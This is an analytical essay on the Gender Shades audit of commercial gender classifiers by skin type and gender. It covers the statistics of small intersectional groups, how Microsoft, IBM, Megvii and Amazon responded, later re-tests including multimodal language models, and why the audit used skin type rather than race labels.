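Checking more groups also produces more differences by chance. Suppose a program is equally accurate for everyone, and a tester checks each group separately with a method that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. With four groups, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). With 32 groups it is about 81%, and with 2,592 the tester should expect around 130 false alarms. Someone who checks that many groups and reports only the worst result will nearly always appear to have found a problem. Gender Shades compared only four groups, and its gaps are far too wide for chance to explain.

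Himmelreich and colleagues describe two ways to treat a group that is too small to give a clear answer. An optimist presumes that a classifier meets some minimum accuracy for every group until the data show otherwise, while a pessimist presumes that it doesn't until the data show that it does. Suppose the minimum is 90%, and a gender classifier correctly labels 19 of the 22 darker-skinned women in the older IJB-A benchmark. By the formula in their paper, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 74% to 98%, so it passes the optimist's test and fails the pessimist's. Microsoft's classifier, which was 79.2% accurate on PPB's 271 darker-skinned women, fails both.

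Giving small groups less weight is the wrong way to avoid the problem because it can hide a program's failures on those groups. Himmelreich and colleagues criticise a rule by Kearns and colleagues that multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the data. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A. Under this rule, a program that misclassified every one of them would have a weighted gap of at most 4.4 points, and would pass if the limit were five points.

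A more promising approach is to use data from larger groups to help estimate results for small ones. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, tested a program that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital. Of the 5,000 patients in their test set, 2,689 were female, 620 of those women were over 80, and only six of the 620 were Hispanic. The method estimates what each gender, age band and race contributes to the program's results in general, then adjusts the estimate for a subgroup, such as those six, if its own data justify it. A penalty discourages large contributions and adjustments. With no penalty, every subgroup keeps its raw figure, and with a huge penalty they all get the same one. The researchers choose the penalty whose estimates best predict held-back data.

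The resulting estimates were considerably more accurate than the raw figures, especially for groups of 25 people or fewer, and the confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower. Herlihy and colleagues also use regression to test whether disadvantages merely add up. They warn that when such a test finds no difference between groups, the sample may just be too small.

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of borrowing to several customers testing the same program. Each customer shares only its group averages and group sizes, and figures from even one other customer improved the estimates. Auditors of a gender classifier could presumably pool their results this way without sharing anyone's photographs.

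Borrowing works if small groups resemble the groups they borrow from, but it could go badly wrong with Face++. A tester with plenty of data on everyone else but only a handful of darker-skinned women would pull the estimate for those women towards 6%, when the actual error rate was nearly 35%. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) takes a more cautious approach and focuses on valid bounds on the uncertainty for very small groups.

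### Is intersectionality about groups or power?

Some critics think better statistics would not address the main problem. Kong argues that intersectionality is about how racism and sexism work together, which dividing people by their attributes does not examine. Training data may contain few Black women because of who collects the pictures, the lack of Black women engineers, and a labour market in which badly paid workers risk losing their jobs if they question instructions. Reporting results for finer subgroups does not change these conditions. Kong's explanation is plausible, but the audit couldn't test it because none of the three companies described its training data.

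Kong also sees no good place to stop dividing. Thirty yes-or-no attributes would produce more than a billion groups. Testers who stop sooner have to decide whose errors count, and a group may be too small to analyse because society has excluded its members. The same objection could be made against *meval*, which limits the number of groups by letting users cap how many attributes it combines, and against Gender Shades, which leaves out age and disability. I don't think this is a reason to prefer fewer groups, though, since testing by gender alone is even more restrictive.

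Finally, Kong denies that equal rates are the same as fairness. If a philosophy department receives applications from 30 white men and three Black women and admits a third of each group, it takes ten white men and one Black woman and remains about as white and male as before. The comparison with error rates is imperfect, because few people would argue that a gender classifier should make fewer errors on Black women than on everyone else to make up for past injustice. But equal error rates aren't enough either, because a company could achieve them by making its program worse for lighter-skinned men, which would help nobody.

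Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, found that Kong's complaint applies widely. They reviewed 30 papers on AI fairness and intersectionality, and 97% dealt in some way with complexity, often by considering many groups. Only 53% dealt with power, even though a paper had to answer just one of the reviewers' questions about power to count. The sample is small and came from one Google Scholar search, so the percentages are rough. Ovalle and colleagues want researchers to also examine the institutions and histories behind the numbers, though they don't reject comparisons between subgroups outright.

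Buolamwini and Gebru's comparison exposed failures that averages concealed. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of PPB but accounted for between 61% and 72% of each product's errors. Microsoft's overall accuracy was still 93.7%. Separate results for gender and for skin type would not have been enough to show who was being misclassified. Face++ almost never misclassified darker-skinned men, but a reader could conclude that it often did from its 16.5% error rate on darker-skinned people as a whole.

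In an extreme case, reporting results only by gender and only by skin type can completely hide differences between the combined groups. If a program misclassified all darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men but nobody else, and the four groups were equal in size, its error rate would be 50% for women, men, darker-skinned people and lighter-skinned people alike. Buolamwini and Gebru also thought justice required more than equal error rates. They wrote that accountability should include ways for people to give consent and seek redress, which their paper didn't address.

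### People the two labels leave out

The audit used only two gender labels, which Buolamwini and Gebru called reductionist. If any of the parliamentarians were nonbinary, meaning neither exclusively a woman nor exclusively a man, the audit would still have counted one of the two labels as correct for them, and a larger sample would not fix this problem.

Os Keyes objected to gender classification itself, which is also called automatic gender recognition. In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Keyes reviewed research papers on the subject. About 95% of them treated gender as having only two categories, and about 72% treated it as something that can't change. Keyes argued that software built on these assumptions is bound to harm transgender people, even if it becomes more accurate by its own standard.

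Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Jacob Paul and Jed Brubaker measured part of that problem in *How Computers See Gender* (2019). They collected 2,450 Instagram photographs people had posted with hashtags describing their own gender, and ran them through commercial services, including Microsoft's and IBM's. On average, the services correctly labeled 98.3% of women and 97.6% of men, but only 87.3% of trans women and 70.5% of trans men. They mislabeled everyone who used the hashtags for agender, genderqueer or nonbinary.

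People who post selfies under such hashtags may not look like other people of the same gender, so the figures for trans women and trans men might differ in another sample. The services would still fail on every nonbinary person, even with better training pictures, because they had no label for nonbinary people.

Kong gives an example from airport security. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary scholar, has described body scanners whose operators must press a button for "male" or "female". Whichever button the operator presses, the scanner is likely to flag some part of Costanza-Chock's body as suspicious. Testers can't compare false alarm rates for nonbinary passengers if neither the machine nor its data has a category for them. A third button might help at an airport, where the operator could ask passengers how they identify, but a gender classifier has only a photograph, which doesn't show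 this.

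## How did the companies respond, and did the errors fall?

On 19 December 2017, about two months before the paper came out, the auditors sent it to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. Security researchers similarly tell a program's maker about a flaw before they tell the public, so that the maker has time to fix it. The version sent to the companies left out their names, to keep each company's results private. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference on 24 February.

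Inioluwa Deborah Raji, then a student at the University of Toronto, worked with Buolamwini to find out how the companies responded. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports that all three released new versions: IBM after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. If the days are counted from the December notice, IBM's release came the day before the conference talk and the other two came in late June.

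IBM was the most forthcoming. It built its own copy of the benchmark and tested the new version of its system on it, and Buolamwini presented those figures along with her own. IBM later called the contact "a very fruitful relationship", according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019). Microsoft cited Gender Shades when it announced its update. Both companies suggested that more varied training pictures had helped, but neither published enough detail for anyone to check this. Megvii seems to have said the least, though Raji and Buolamwini looked only at English-language sources.

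### The re-test

On 21 August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the new versions on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, again leaving out any face that a program failed to detect. They added two products that the first audit hadn't covered. One was Amazon's Rekognition, which Amazon was selling to police departments. The other came from Kairos, a small company whose founder had responded publicly to Gender Shades. These are the percentages of each group that the programs misclassified, with the 2017 figure first where there is one:

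| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM | Amazon | Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 → 0.5 | 10.0 → 1.6 | 12.1 → 4.4 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 → 1.5 | 34.5 → 4.1 | 34.7 → 17.0 | 31.4 | 22.5 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 → 0.3 | 0.7 → 1.3 | 12.0 → 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 → 0.3 | 6.0 → 1.0 | 7.1 → 2.4 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.8 → 0.5 | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

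(The 2017 figure for Face++ on lighter-skinned women was probably nearer 10%, so the true improvement there was larger.)

The error rate on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 percentage points for IBM, 19.3 for Microsoft and 30.4 for Face++. Microsoft's program misclassified about 56 of the 271 darker-skinned women in 2017 and about four in the later test. IBM's program still misclassified about one in six. The gap between each product's best and worst group shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM.

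The mix of IBM's errors also changed. The number of darker-skinned women it labelled male fell from about 94 to about 46, while the number of darker-skinned men it labelled female fell from about 38 to two. Nearly all of its remaining errors on darker-skinned people were women labelled male, and moving the classification threshold might have corrected some of them.

Amazon's program had an overall error rate of 8.66%, but it misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women, or about 85 people, compared with four darker-skinned men and no lighter-skinned men. Kairos's error rates were 6.60% overall and 22.50% for darker-skinned women. Both products were about as accurate overall as the three named ones had been a year earlier and, like them, did worst on darker-skinned women.

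Raji and Buolamwini think the audit caused the improvement, and the circumstances support them. All three named companies improved within about seven months, they improved most on the group the audit had singled out, and two of them mentioned the audit when they announced their updates. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had tested those two products on the benchmark in 2017, and they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The re-test used the same portraits, so its lower error rates show that poor photographs hadn't made the 2017 errors unavoidable.

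IBM reported that its new version had an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found a rate of 16.97%. Much of the difference probably comes from IBM counting only labels to which its program gave a confidence above 99%. For example, if a program misclassifies 46 of 271 women, and a confidence rule throws out 100 of the labels, 40 of them wrong, then 6 errors remain among 171 women, which is 3.5%. The program is no better at classifying faces, and 100 women now have no label.

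### Amazon objects

News outlets reported on the re-test in January 2019, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, responded the next day. Matt Wood, AWS's general manager for artificial intelligence, called the research misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

Wood's main complaint was that the researchers had tested the wrong thing. Raji and Buolamwini wrote of exposing weaknesses in "commercial facial recognition products", but they had tested gender classification. Rekognition does both, using different software trained on different data, and Wood was right that accuracy at one does not indicate accuracy at the other. *Note to Press* (2019), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, made the same criticism of newspapers. It quoted a New York Times story that correctly described the test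 as one of telling gender but began with Amazon's sales to police who wanted to identify suspects.

The objection doesn't apply to the 31.37% figure, though, because Amazon also sold gender classification. Buolamwini replied that any system that analyses faces needs checking for harmful bias (Biometric Update, *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*). That May, in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), she told a committee of the US House of Representatives that face recognition was one of a family of tasks and asked lawmakers not to regulate that task alone. One of her examples was a report that IBM had used New York police footage to develop a tool for searching video by skin tone. Such a tool could help police to profile people without identifying them.

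Wood also said the researchers had used an outdated version, since Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018. They ran the test in August on the version then on sale, but the results may no longer have described the product by the time they came out.

Wood also complained that the researchers hadn't disclosed their confidence threshold, and said results were very different at the level Amazon recommended. The researchers had accepted whichever label each program scored as more likely, however low the confidence, and had done so for all five products. Under that rule, Amazon's product did worst on darker-skinned women, while Microsoft's did well. The 99% threshold in Wood's post is advice to police using face recognition, which he describes as a separate tool from face analysis. Some police weren't following that advice. A spokesperson for the sheriff's office in Washington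 County, Oregon, an Amazon customer, told Gizmodo that the office did not "set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold".

ITIF was confused about the same point. It wrote that IBM had found an error rate of 3.46% where the initial study reported 16.97%. The initial study reported 34.7%; the 16.97% was for IBM's improved version, with every label counted.

Amazon had run its own test on 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnicities and found no significant difference in the accuracy of gender classification. The sample was much larger than the 1,270 parliamentarians in Gender Shades, but Wood gave no error rates and didn't say whether Amazon had compared women of one ethnicity with women of another or had averaged women and men together. Wood also reported that Rekognition had produced no false matches when Amazon compared parliamentary portraits with a million other images at the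 99% threshold. That test measured face recognition rather than gender classification, and Wood didn't give its false non-match rate.

Around 45 researchers from universities and companies then signed an open letter calling on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police, according to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition*. Amazon did not stop until the following year.

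### Would the programs do as well on other faces?

A company that knows which test its critics will use can raise its score without improving its product much, even if it doesn't cheat. Its engineers might train 20 versions of a program and release whichever does best on the test. Part of that version's lead will be luck with those particular faces and won't carry over to others. They might also add training pictures that resemble the ones in the test, such as official portraits of African politicians, which would do little to improve results on a badly lit snapshot of a teenager.

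Raji and Buolamwini hadn't given the portraits to any company before the re-test. But Gender Shades explained how to rebuild the collection from public websites, and IBM more or less did so. In 2023, looking back on their study, they acknowledged that the companies might have fitted their programs to the benchmark and that the gains might not hold elsewhere.

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru, Buolamwini and colleagues, 2020) used a different set of faces from Gender Shades. The team collected 20 pictures each of 80 celebrities, split equally among darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. In October 2019 they ran three companies' products on the pictures. Microsoft's misclassified gender in one of the 1,600 pictures, and Amazon's in about four. Clarifai's, which had never been publicly audited, was 19.1 percentage points less accurate on darker-skinned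 women than on lighter-skinned men.

These results suggest that Microsoft's progress extended beyond parliamentarians, and they fit Amazon's claim to have improved. However, celebrities are an easy test. Microsoft's service could name 98.7% of the people in the pictures, so its developers must have had other photographs of them and may have used some to train the gender classifier.

The same products did far worse at guessing age. Raji and colleagues accepted any answer within eight years of the truth, and the accuracy gap between the best group and darker-skinned women was still about 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon. Clarifai's gap was only 11 points, but its program was right just 55% of the time. The researchers suggest that public audits may push companies to fix only the task under audit. They may well be right, but one unaudited company and one extra task are limited evidence,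 and age is harder to guess than gender for everybody.

A harder test came from cricket. Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, took player photographs of 5,648 men and 931 women from a cricket website and ran them through the services of Amazon, Microsoft and Face++. They compared players from Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa with players from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies. All three products misclassified fewer than 2% of the men from either set of countries. The women's error rates were quite different:

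| Women misclassified | Amazon | Microsoft | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, New Zealand, England, South Africa | 4.6% | 3.7% | 10.3% |
| India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, West Indies | 17.9% | 11.7% | 38.8% |

Face++ had misclassified 4.1% of darker-skinned women on the parliamentary benchmark in 2018. Here it misclassified more than a third of the second group of women, about the same as its error rate in 2017. That group has 369 women, so the margin of error is only about five points either way.

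This suggests that Megvii's program was fitted to the benchmark, but there are other explanations. The groups are defined by country rather than skin tone, and most of the women in the second group are South Asian, whom the parliamentary benchmark hardly covered. Megvii may also have changed its program after 2018. Nobody ran the 2018 version on the cricketers, which would have been necessary to separate these explanations.

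The study does show how much a program's accuracy depends on the test pictures. Microsoft's program was 100% accurate on a set of studio portraits of people in India and 80% accurate on FairFace, a set of more varied everyday photographs. When Jaiswal and colleagues added heavy colour noise to the cricketers' pictures, Face++'s accuracy fell to 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### The products since

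In June 2020, during the US protests after the police killing of George Floyd, IBM announced that it was leaving the market for general-purpose face recognition and analysis, and it shut down its service. The same week, Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition for a year, which it later extended, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to police without a federal law regulating it. These decisions were mostly about surveillance, and only IBM's ended a gender classifier.

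In June 2022, Microsoft announced that its Face service would stop inferring gender, age, emotion and several other attributes. Existing customers had a year to stop using these features. The company said such guesses could lead to stereotyping and discrimination. Accuracy can't have been the main reason, because Microsoft's gender classifier had the lowest error rate of the five in the re-test. Raji and colleagues had also warned in 2020 that evening out the errors of a gender classifier may be a poor goal if the task itself harms transgender and nonbinary people.

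Amazon and Megvii kept selling gender recognition. *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives* (Silva and Valença, 2026) treats Amazon's Rekognition and Megvii's Face++ as gender recognition tools that anyone can buy, and criticises both for disclosing too little about their training data. Google has removed gender labels from its Vision AI service. Silva and Valença reviewed the companies' policies and practices but didn't measure error rates.

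### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have compared a commercial product's results by gender and skin tone together, as Gender Shades did, in 2025 or 2026. Newer tests of gender classification group people in other ways.

The closest thing to a current commercial test is *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025), which compared people with and without Down syndrome. Amazon's program was about 7 points less accurate on people with Down syndrome, and Clarifai's was about 4 points less accurate. All of Amazon's errors in that group were men labelled female. The researchers then considered only labels with at least 99% confidence, as Amazon had told its critics to do in 2019. This stricter threshold widened the gaps to 24 points for Amazon and 15 for Clarifai.

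A customer no longer needs a dedicated gender classifier, because general-purpose AI models will answer the question if someone shows them a face. Google took the labels out of Vision AI, but its Gemini models can still supply them. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, gave this task to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer Gemini models have since overtaken, and to three smaller models that anyone can download. The pictures came from two collections of videos called Casual Conversations, with 120 pictures of women and 120 of men from each. These are the percentages that each model misclassified:

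| Model | Women, first collection | Men, first collection | Women, second collection | Men, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.8% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3n | 0.8% | 1.7% | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 5.8% | 2.5% | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 6.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% | 57.5% |

Apart from Phi-4's sharp drop in performance on the second collection, the gaps between women and men are small and don't all run in the same direction. But Elobaid doesn't break these errors down by skin tone, although both collections record it. Gemini's 5.8% error rate for women represents seven errors among 120 women. The table would look the same if 40 of those women had darker skin and all seven errors fell on them, which would make their error rate 17.5%.

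Two studies of free software looked at race, and both found the worst results for Black people. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) adapted CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, to predict gender. Given a random pair of faces, one from each gender, the model ranked them in the right order about 95% of the time for Black faces and 99.8% of the time for White faces.

The other study, *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), produced figures worse than any in Gender Shades. It used two versions of an image generator to make pictures of people and ran three free gender classifiers on them. On the older generator's pictures of Black women, InsightFace was right 39.5% of the time and DeepFace 32.5%. Both were right 58.5% of the time on pictures from the newer generator. Generated faces are an imperfect test, because the "correct" gender is only what the researchers asked for, and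 the generator may not have drawn it convincingly. But that is unlikely to explain the low scores, because the third classifier, from the makers of the FairFace collection, was right at least 95.5% of the time on women of every race in the study.

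## Why did the authors label skin type rather than race?

Buolamwini and Gebru could have grouped the parliamentarians by race, as Klare and colleagues had grouped people in mug shots. They explain briefly why they chose skin type, and Buolamwini gives a longer version in her thesis. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. People in the same racial category can look very different, so a test set can include plenty of Black people and still leave out those with the darkest skin.
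2. Racial categories differ between countries and change over time.
3. Skin type is visible in a photograph, so it describes a picture of a face more precisely than race does.
4. Skin type also affects how well a camera records a face, because default settings suit lighter skin.
5. So a test of face analysis software should group people by skin type.

Good evidence supports most of the premises, but it is less clear that they justify recording only skin type rather than both skin type and race.

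### Variation within a race

In the United States, people who call themselves Black have skin of many shades. Buolamwini attributes this partly to segregation laws, which followed the "one-drop rule" and counted people as Black if they had a certain share of African ancestry, from a quarter down to 1/32, depending on the state. Someone whose ancestors were nearly all European could therefore be legally Black.

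An average for a category this varied can mislead. Here is an invented test of a gender classifier on 1,000 Black people:

| Group | People | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-toned | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| Dark-toned | 400 | 48 | 12% |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

The 6% average is three times the true rate for the medium-toned people and half the true rate for the dark-toned people. It would also change with the mix of people tested.

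The mix of skin tones varies a lot between samples of Black Americans. *The Unceasing Significance of Colorism* (Monk, 2021) compares two surveys that measured skin tone on the same scale. About 18% of the Black respondents were light-skinned in a survey of disadvantaged families, compared with nearly 45% in a survey of college freshmen. If a program misclassified 2% of light-skinned people and 12% of everyone else, its error rate for Black people would be 10.2% in the first sample and 7.5% in the second.

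Collections of celebrity photographs, which are easy to gather, could be skewed even further toward lighter skin. Buolamwini suggests that lighter-skinned Black people may be more likely to become celebrities. A tester using these photographs could include the right number of Black people and still learn little about how the software handles dark skin.

### Unequal outcomes by skin tone

The surveys differ because skin tone is linked to social class among Black Americans. Monk traces this link to slavery, when owners favoured lighter-skinned people, many of whom were conceived through sexual violence by white men, and gave them work that made it easier to learn to read or practise a trade. Sociologists call the preference for lighter skin and more European features colorism.

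Among Americans aged 25 to 44, White people had on average 10.2 months more education than Black people, while the gap between the lightest- and darkest-skinned Black people was 15.4 months. These figures come from different surveys, and the comparison is a little unfair because the first gap is between the averages of two groups and the second is between the extremes of one. Monk also cites economists who found that Black workers with dark skin earned 34.5% less than White workers, and those with medium skin 26.5% less. For Black workers with light skin, the gap was small and could have been due to chance.

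Monk (2018), in *The color of punishment*, found that darker-skinned Black Americans were also more likely to have been arrested or imprisoned than lighter-skinned Black Americans, even after allowing for differences in education, income, drug use, childhood delinquency and neighbourhood. The differences by skin tone were often as large as those between Black and White people, or larger. Monk cautions that survey data of this kind can't establish that skin tone was the cause.

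These findings are a good reason to care about skin tone as well as race. But skin tone may affect employers and police officers in ways that it doesn't affect a gender classifier, so the findings don't show that software makes more mistakes on darker-skinned Black people than on lighter-skinned ones.

Race labels would have produced nearly the same two groups that Gender Shades compares in its best-known results. Buolamwini writes that people with type IV skin would not be considered White by US norms, so the line between types III and IV falls close to the line between White and non-White people. The main comparison is also mostly between African and European politicians. The separate results for types IV, V and VI are more relevant to variation among Black people.

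People with the same skin type also vary a lot. In the thesis, Buolamwini shows four people from the United States, India, Peru and the Philippines who could all count as type IV. If a program did well on Peruvian faces and badly on Filipino ones, an average for type IV would hide the difference, just as a racial average can. Buolamwini acknowledges that skin type is an imprecise proxy for ethnicity, and wants researchers to study other features too, such as the nose, which one earlier experiment found mattered most for gender classification.

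### How much do racial categories change?

The US census shows how much race statistics can depend on procedure. Starr and Pao (2024) explain in *The Multiracial Complication* that census-takers used to decide what race people were. From 1970, when the census went fully by mail, people answered for themselves. They could choose only one race until 2000, when the form let them mark several.

The 2020 census began asking people who ticked White or Black to write in their origins as well, and an algorithm then reclassified anyone whose origins didn't seem to fit the box. If someone ticked White and wrote "Argentina", it counted them as both White and "some other race". If they ticked White and wrote "South African", it counted them as both White and Black. A white South African who moved to the United States could therefore have added to the recorded growth in the multiracial population.

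The multiracial share of the population was 3.4% in a Census Bureau survey in 2019 and 10.2% in the 2020 census. Starr and Pao argue that most of the increase was an illusion. Over the previous decade, the multiracial count had grown fastest among people over 65, by almost 700%, and so many of them are unlikely to have changed their minds about their race. But *Rise of Multiracials* finds evidence of some natural growth, particularly among Asian and Black Americans.

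Governments can also put members of one family in different racial categories. Buolamwini gives the example of Sandra Laing, whom the apartheid government classified as "coloured" because of her skin colour and hair. Laing's parents were Afrikaners, as were the earlier generations of her family in the records Buolamwini mentions.

### Race labels in face datasets

The people who build face datasets rarely explain what they mean by race. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, examined 92 image databases used or discussed in recent papers on face analysis. Fifteen had a race label for each image. Only six of those came with an explanation of how the labels were assigned, and only three with a source for the categories.

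Even that count overstates how well race labels were documented, because Scheuerman and colleagues treated skin colour as a kind of race label and so included PPB. Two of the three datasets with a source were PPB and an IBM dataset that also recorded skin colour. Of the other 13 datasets, only four came with an explanation and one with a source.

Racial categories vary widely between databases. One database divided people into "Caucasian" and "Moroccan", while another used White, Asian, Black and Indian. The makers of MORPH, a collection built from public records, found 33 people whose race differed from one record to another. They settled these cases by majority, by agreement within the team, or by choosing "Other".

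But poor documentation doesn't prove that annotators disagree. Khan and Fu (2021) tested agreement more directly in *One Label, One Billion Faces*. They took four datasets that all used the categories Black, White, East Asian and South Asian, or close equivalents, and trained a program on each to predict its race labels, so each program learned one dataset's unwritten rules for assigning race. They then gave all four programs the same faces and measured how often they agreed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

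Black was the most consistent category, with a score of 0.78, followed by East Asian at 0.73, South Asian at 0.645 and White at 0.615. This is awkward for Buolamwini and Gebru's argument, since their examples of unstable labels are mostly about who counts as Black. Khan and Fu suspect that the datasets agree because they all contain a narrow range of Black faces. To check, they collected pictures of eight ethnic groups:

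| Ethnic group | Faces | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
| Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

The programs agreed far more about Gambians than about Ethiopians. Khan and Fu think this may be because most African Americans have ancestors from West or Central Africa, so datasets full of American pictures would contain few East African faces. The samples are small, but the gap fits their explanation.

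It also suggests that race labels would have worked better on PPB than the argument implies. PPB's six countries include Iceland and Senegal, which almost surrounds Gambia. Annotators would probably have agreed about the race of most members of parliament from these two countries. Rwanda is harder to predict, since Khan and Fu tested no Rwandans.

The programs might disagree because the datasets follow different rules or because some datasets lack certain kinds of faces. Khan and Fu tried to separate these explanations by splitting each dataset into thirds and training a program on each third. For three of the four datasets, those programs agreed with one another more than the original four did, despite having less training data. Khan and Fu conclude that the rules conflict. But if a dataset contains no Ethiopians, all three of its thirds lack them too, and the programs trained on those thirds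 could easily make the same mistakes. Missing faces may therefore explain more of the disagreement than Khan and Fu allow.

### Does an unstable label spoil a test?

A label can be useful within one test even if its definition varies around the world. Suppose one country counts people as elderly from 60 and another from 70. A tester who picks either age and applies it to everyone can find out whether a program does worse on elderly people. Similarly, if the same annotators label every face in a collection by the same rule, testers can compare the resulting groups, even if someone in another country would have grouped the faces differently.

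Race labels cause problems when people combine them from different sources or apply a result from one place in another. MORPH's records had inconsistent race labels for 33 people, presumably because different officials had filled them in. As Khan and Fu point out, a person who is Black in the United States may not be Black in Brazil, so a Brazilian company can't be sure whom an American test result for Black people covers. Skin type has an advantage here because annotators in both countries can use the same chart. That matters for a benchmark like PPB, which covers six countries.

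Skin colour isn't fixed either. The chart Buolamwini used describes type III skin as tanning gradually and type IV as tanning very easily. A woman's Fitzpatrick type doesn't change when she tans, but annotators working from portraits can judge only how dark she looks. They might label her type III in January and type IV after a sunny August, which would move her from the lighter group to the darker one, while her race label would probably stay the same.

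Tanning is mainly a problem near the boundary between lighter and darker skin, since it won't make a pale Finn look like a typical Senegalese politician. But race labels are also least reliable near their boundaries, while people largely agree on how to label Icelanders and Gambians. The instability of race labels is therefore a weaker reason to prefer skin type than it first appears. The claim that skin type is "more visually precise" depends partly on how well annotators can judge it from a photograph, which is a separate and difficult question.

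### What the camera records

Skin type has an advantage over race labels because it relates more directly to how a camera records a face. A camera's exposure determines how bright a picture comes out. If the exposure is set for a light face, a dark face under the same lamp may come out too dark, with little contrast between its features. Suppose a camera records brightness in 256 steps. The shadow beside the nose might be 40 steps darker than the cheek on a well-exposed face, but only eight steps darker on an underexposed one. A gender classifier would then have much less detail to use.

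Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2009 work by Roth for the claim that default camera settings favour lighter skin, and give no exposure measurements of their own. If they are right, how well a camera exposes a face depends on how much light the skin reflects, which a race label indicates only roughly.

Buolamwini doesn't think cameras explain her results, though. In the thesis she points to the South African check, in which the gaps persisted despite consistent lighting. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because if a photographer used the same settings for every member and those settings suited lighter faces, the darker faces would be consistently underexposed.

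The results for men count against a simple version of the camera explanation. Poor exposure should make men's faces harder to classify too, yet Microsoft's program classified every darker-skinned South African man correctly. Underexposure could still cause errors only on women if the program tends to label unclear faces "male". Settling this requires experiments that change a picture's brightness without changing the face. The camera argument was a good reason to check for differences in accuracy by skin type, whether or not exposure caused them.

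### The exception for criminal records

Buolamwini and Gebru say race labels are suitable for detecting discrimination in some other kinds of data, such as records used to predict whether someone will commit another crime. They don't explain why, but it's probably because software that makes these predictions works from a person's history and never receives a picture of their skin.

The labels in those records are no more stable, however. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) examined the best-known example, a 2016 report by the news organisation ProPublica that COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, treated Black defendants in Broward County, Florida, more harshly than White ones. The county's records used six categories: Black, White, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and Other. Jeff Larson, one of the journalists, told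 Hanna and colleagues that he didn't know how the county had assigned people to these categories. The sociologist Pamela Oliver, who studies imprisonment in Wisconsin, told them that one person's race can change between records even within a single jurisdiction.

People within a racial category differ in these records too, as Monk's findings on arrests suggest. If race labels had to be ruled out because the categories are varied and unstable, they would have to be ruled out for these records as well. The important difference is that face analysis software receives a picture of someone's skin. This is a strong reason to record skin type when testing such software, but it doesn't show that testers should stop recording race.

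Buolamwini writes that measuring appearance directly is more useful when the aim is to find out how particular facial characteristics affect accuracy. A tester who wants to know whether a product fails Black women has a different question, and theorists of race also object to using skin tone as a substitute for race. Buolamwini suggests that analysts in each country could use results by skin type to work out which local groups are most at risk. They would need to know how skin type relates to race there, and PPB has no race labels to help them.

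## What can race labels show that skin tone cannot?

Race has several dimensions, and how skin type relates to race depends on which one someone means. Hanna and colleagues at Google adapt a list of these dimensions from the sociologist Wendy Roth's *The multiple dimensions of race* (2016). They argue that researchers should choose the dimension that suits the outcome they are studying.

A woman in Boston whose parents came from Cape Verde might describe herself in her own words as "Cape Verdean". This is her racial identity, and it would be useful to someone studying how people vote or where they choose to live. If a form limits her choices, she might tick "Black". This is her racial self-classification, which is how she would be recorded in population counts and disease statistics.

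Her observed race is the race other people think she is. A security guard who watches her walk into a shop thinks she is Latina, and this judgement from appearance is what matters for racial profiling. A landlord who hears her accent and Portuguese surname on the phone thinks she is White, and judgements like this matter for discrimination in housing and at work. Her reflected race is the race she believes others think she is. She thinks most people see her as Black, which helps explain when she feels discriminated against. Her phenotype is her physical features: medium-brown skin, curly hair and a narrow nose. Researchers can use it in many of the same studies as observed race without fitting her into a category.

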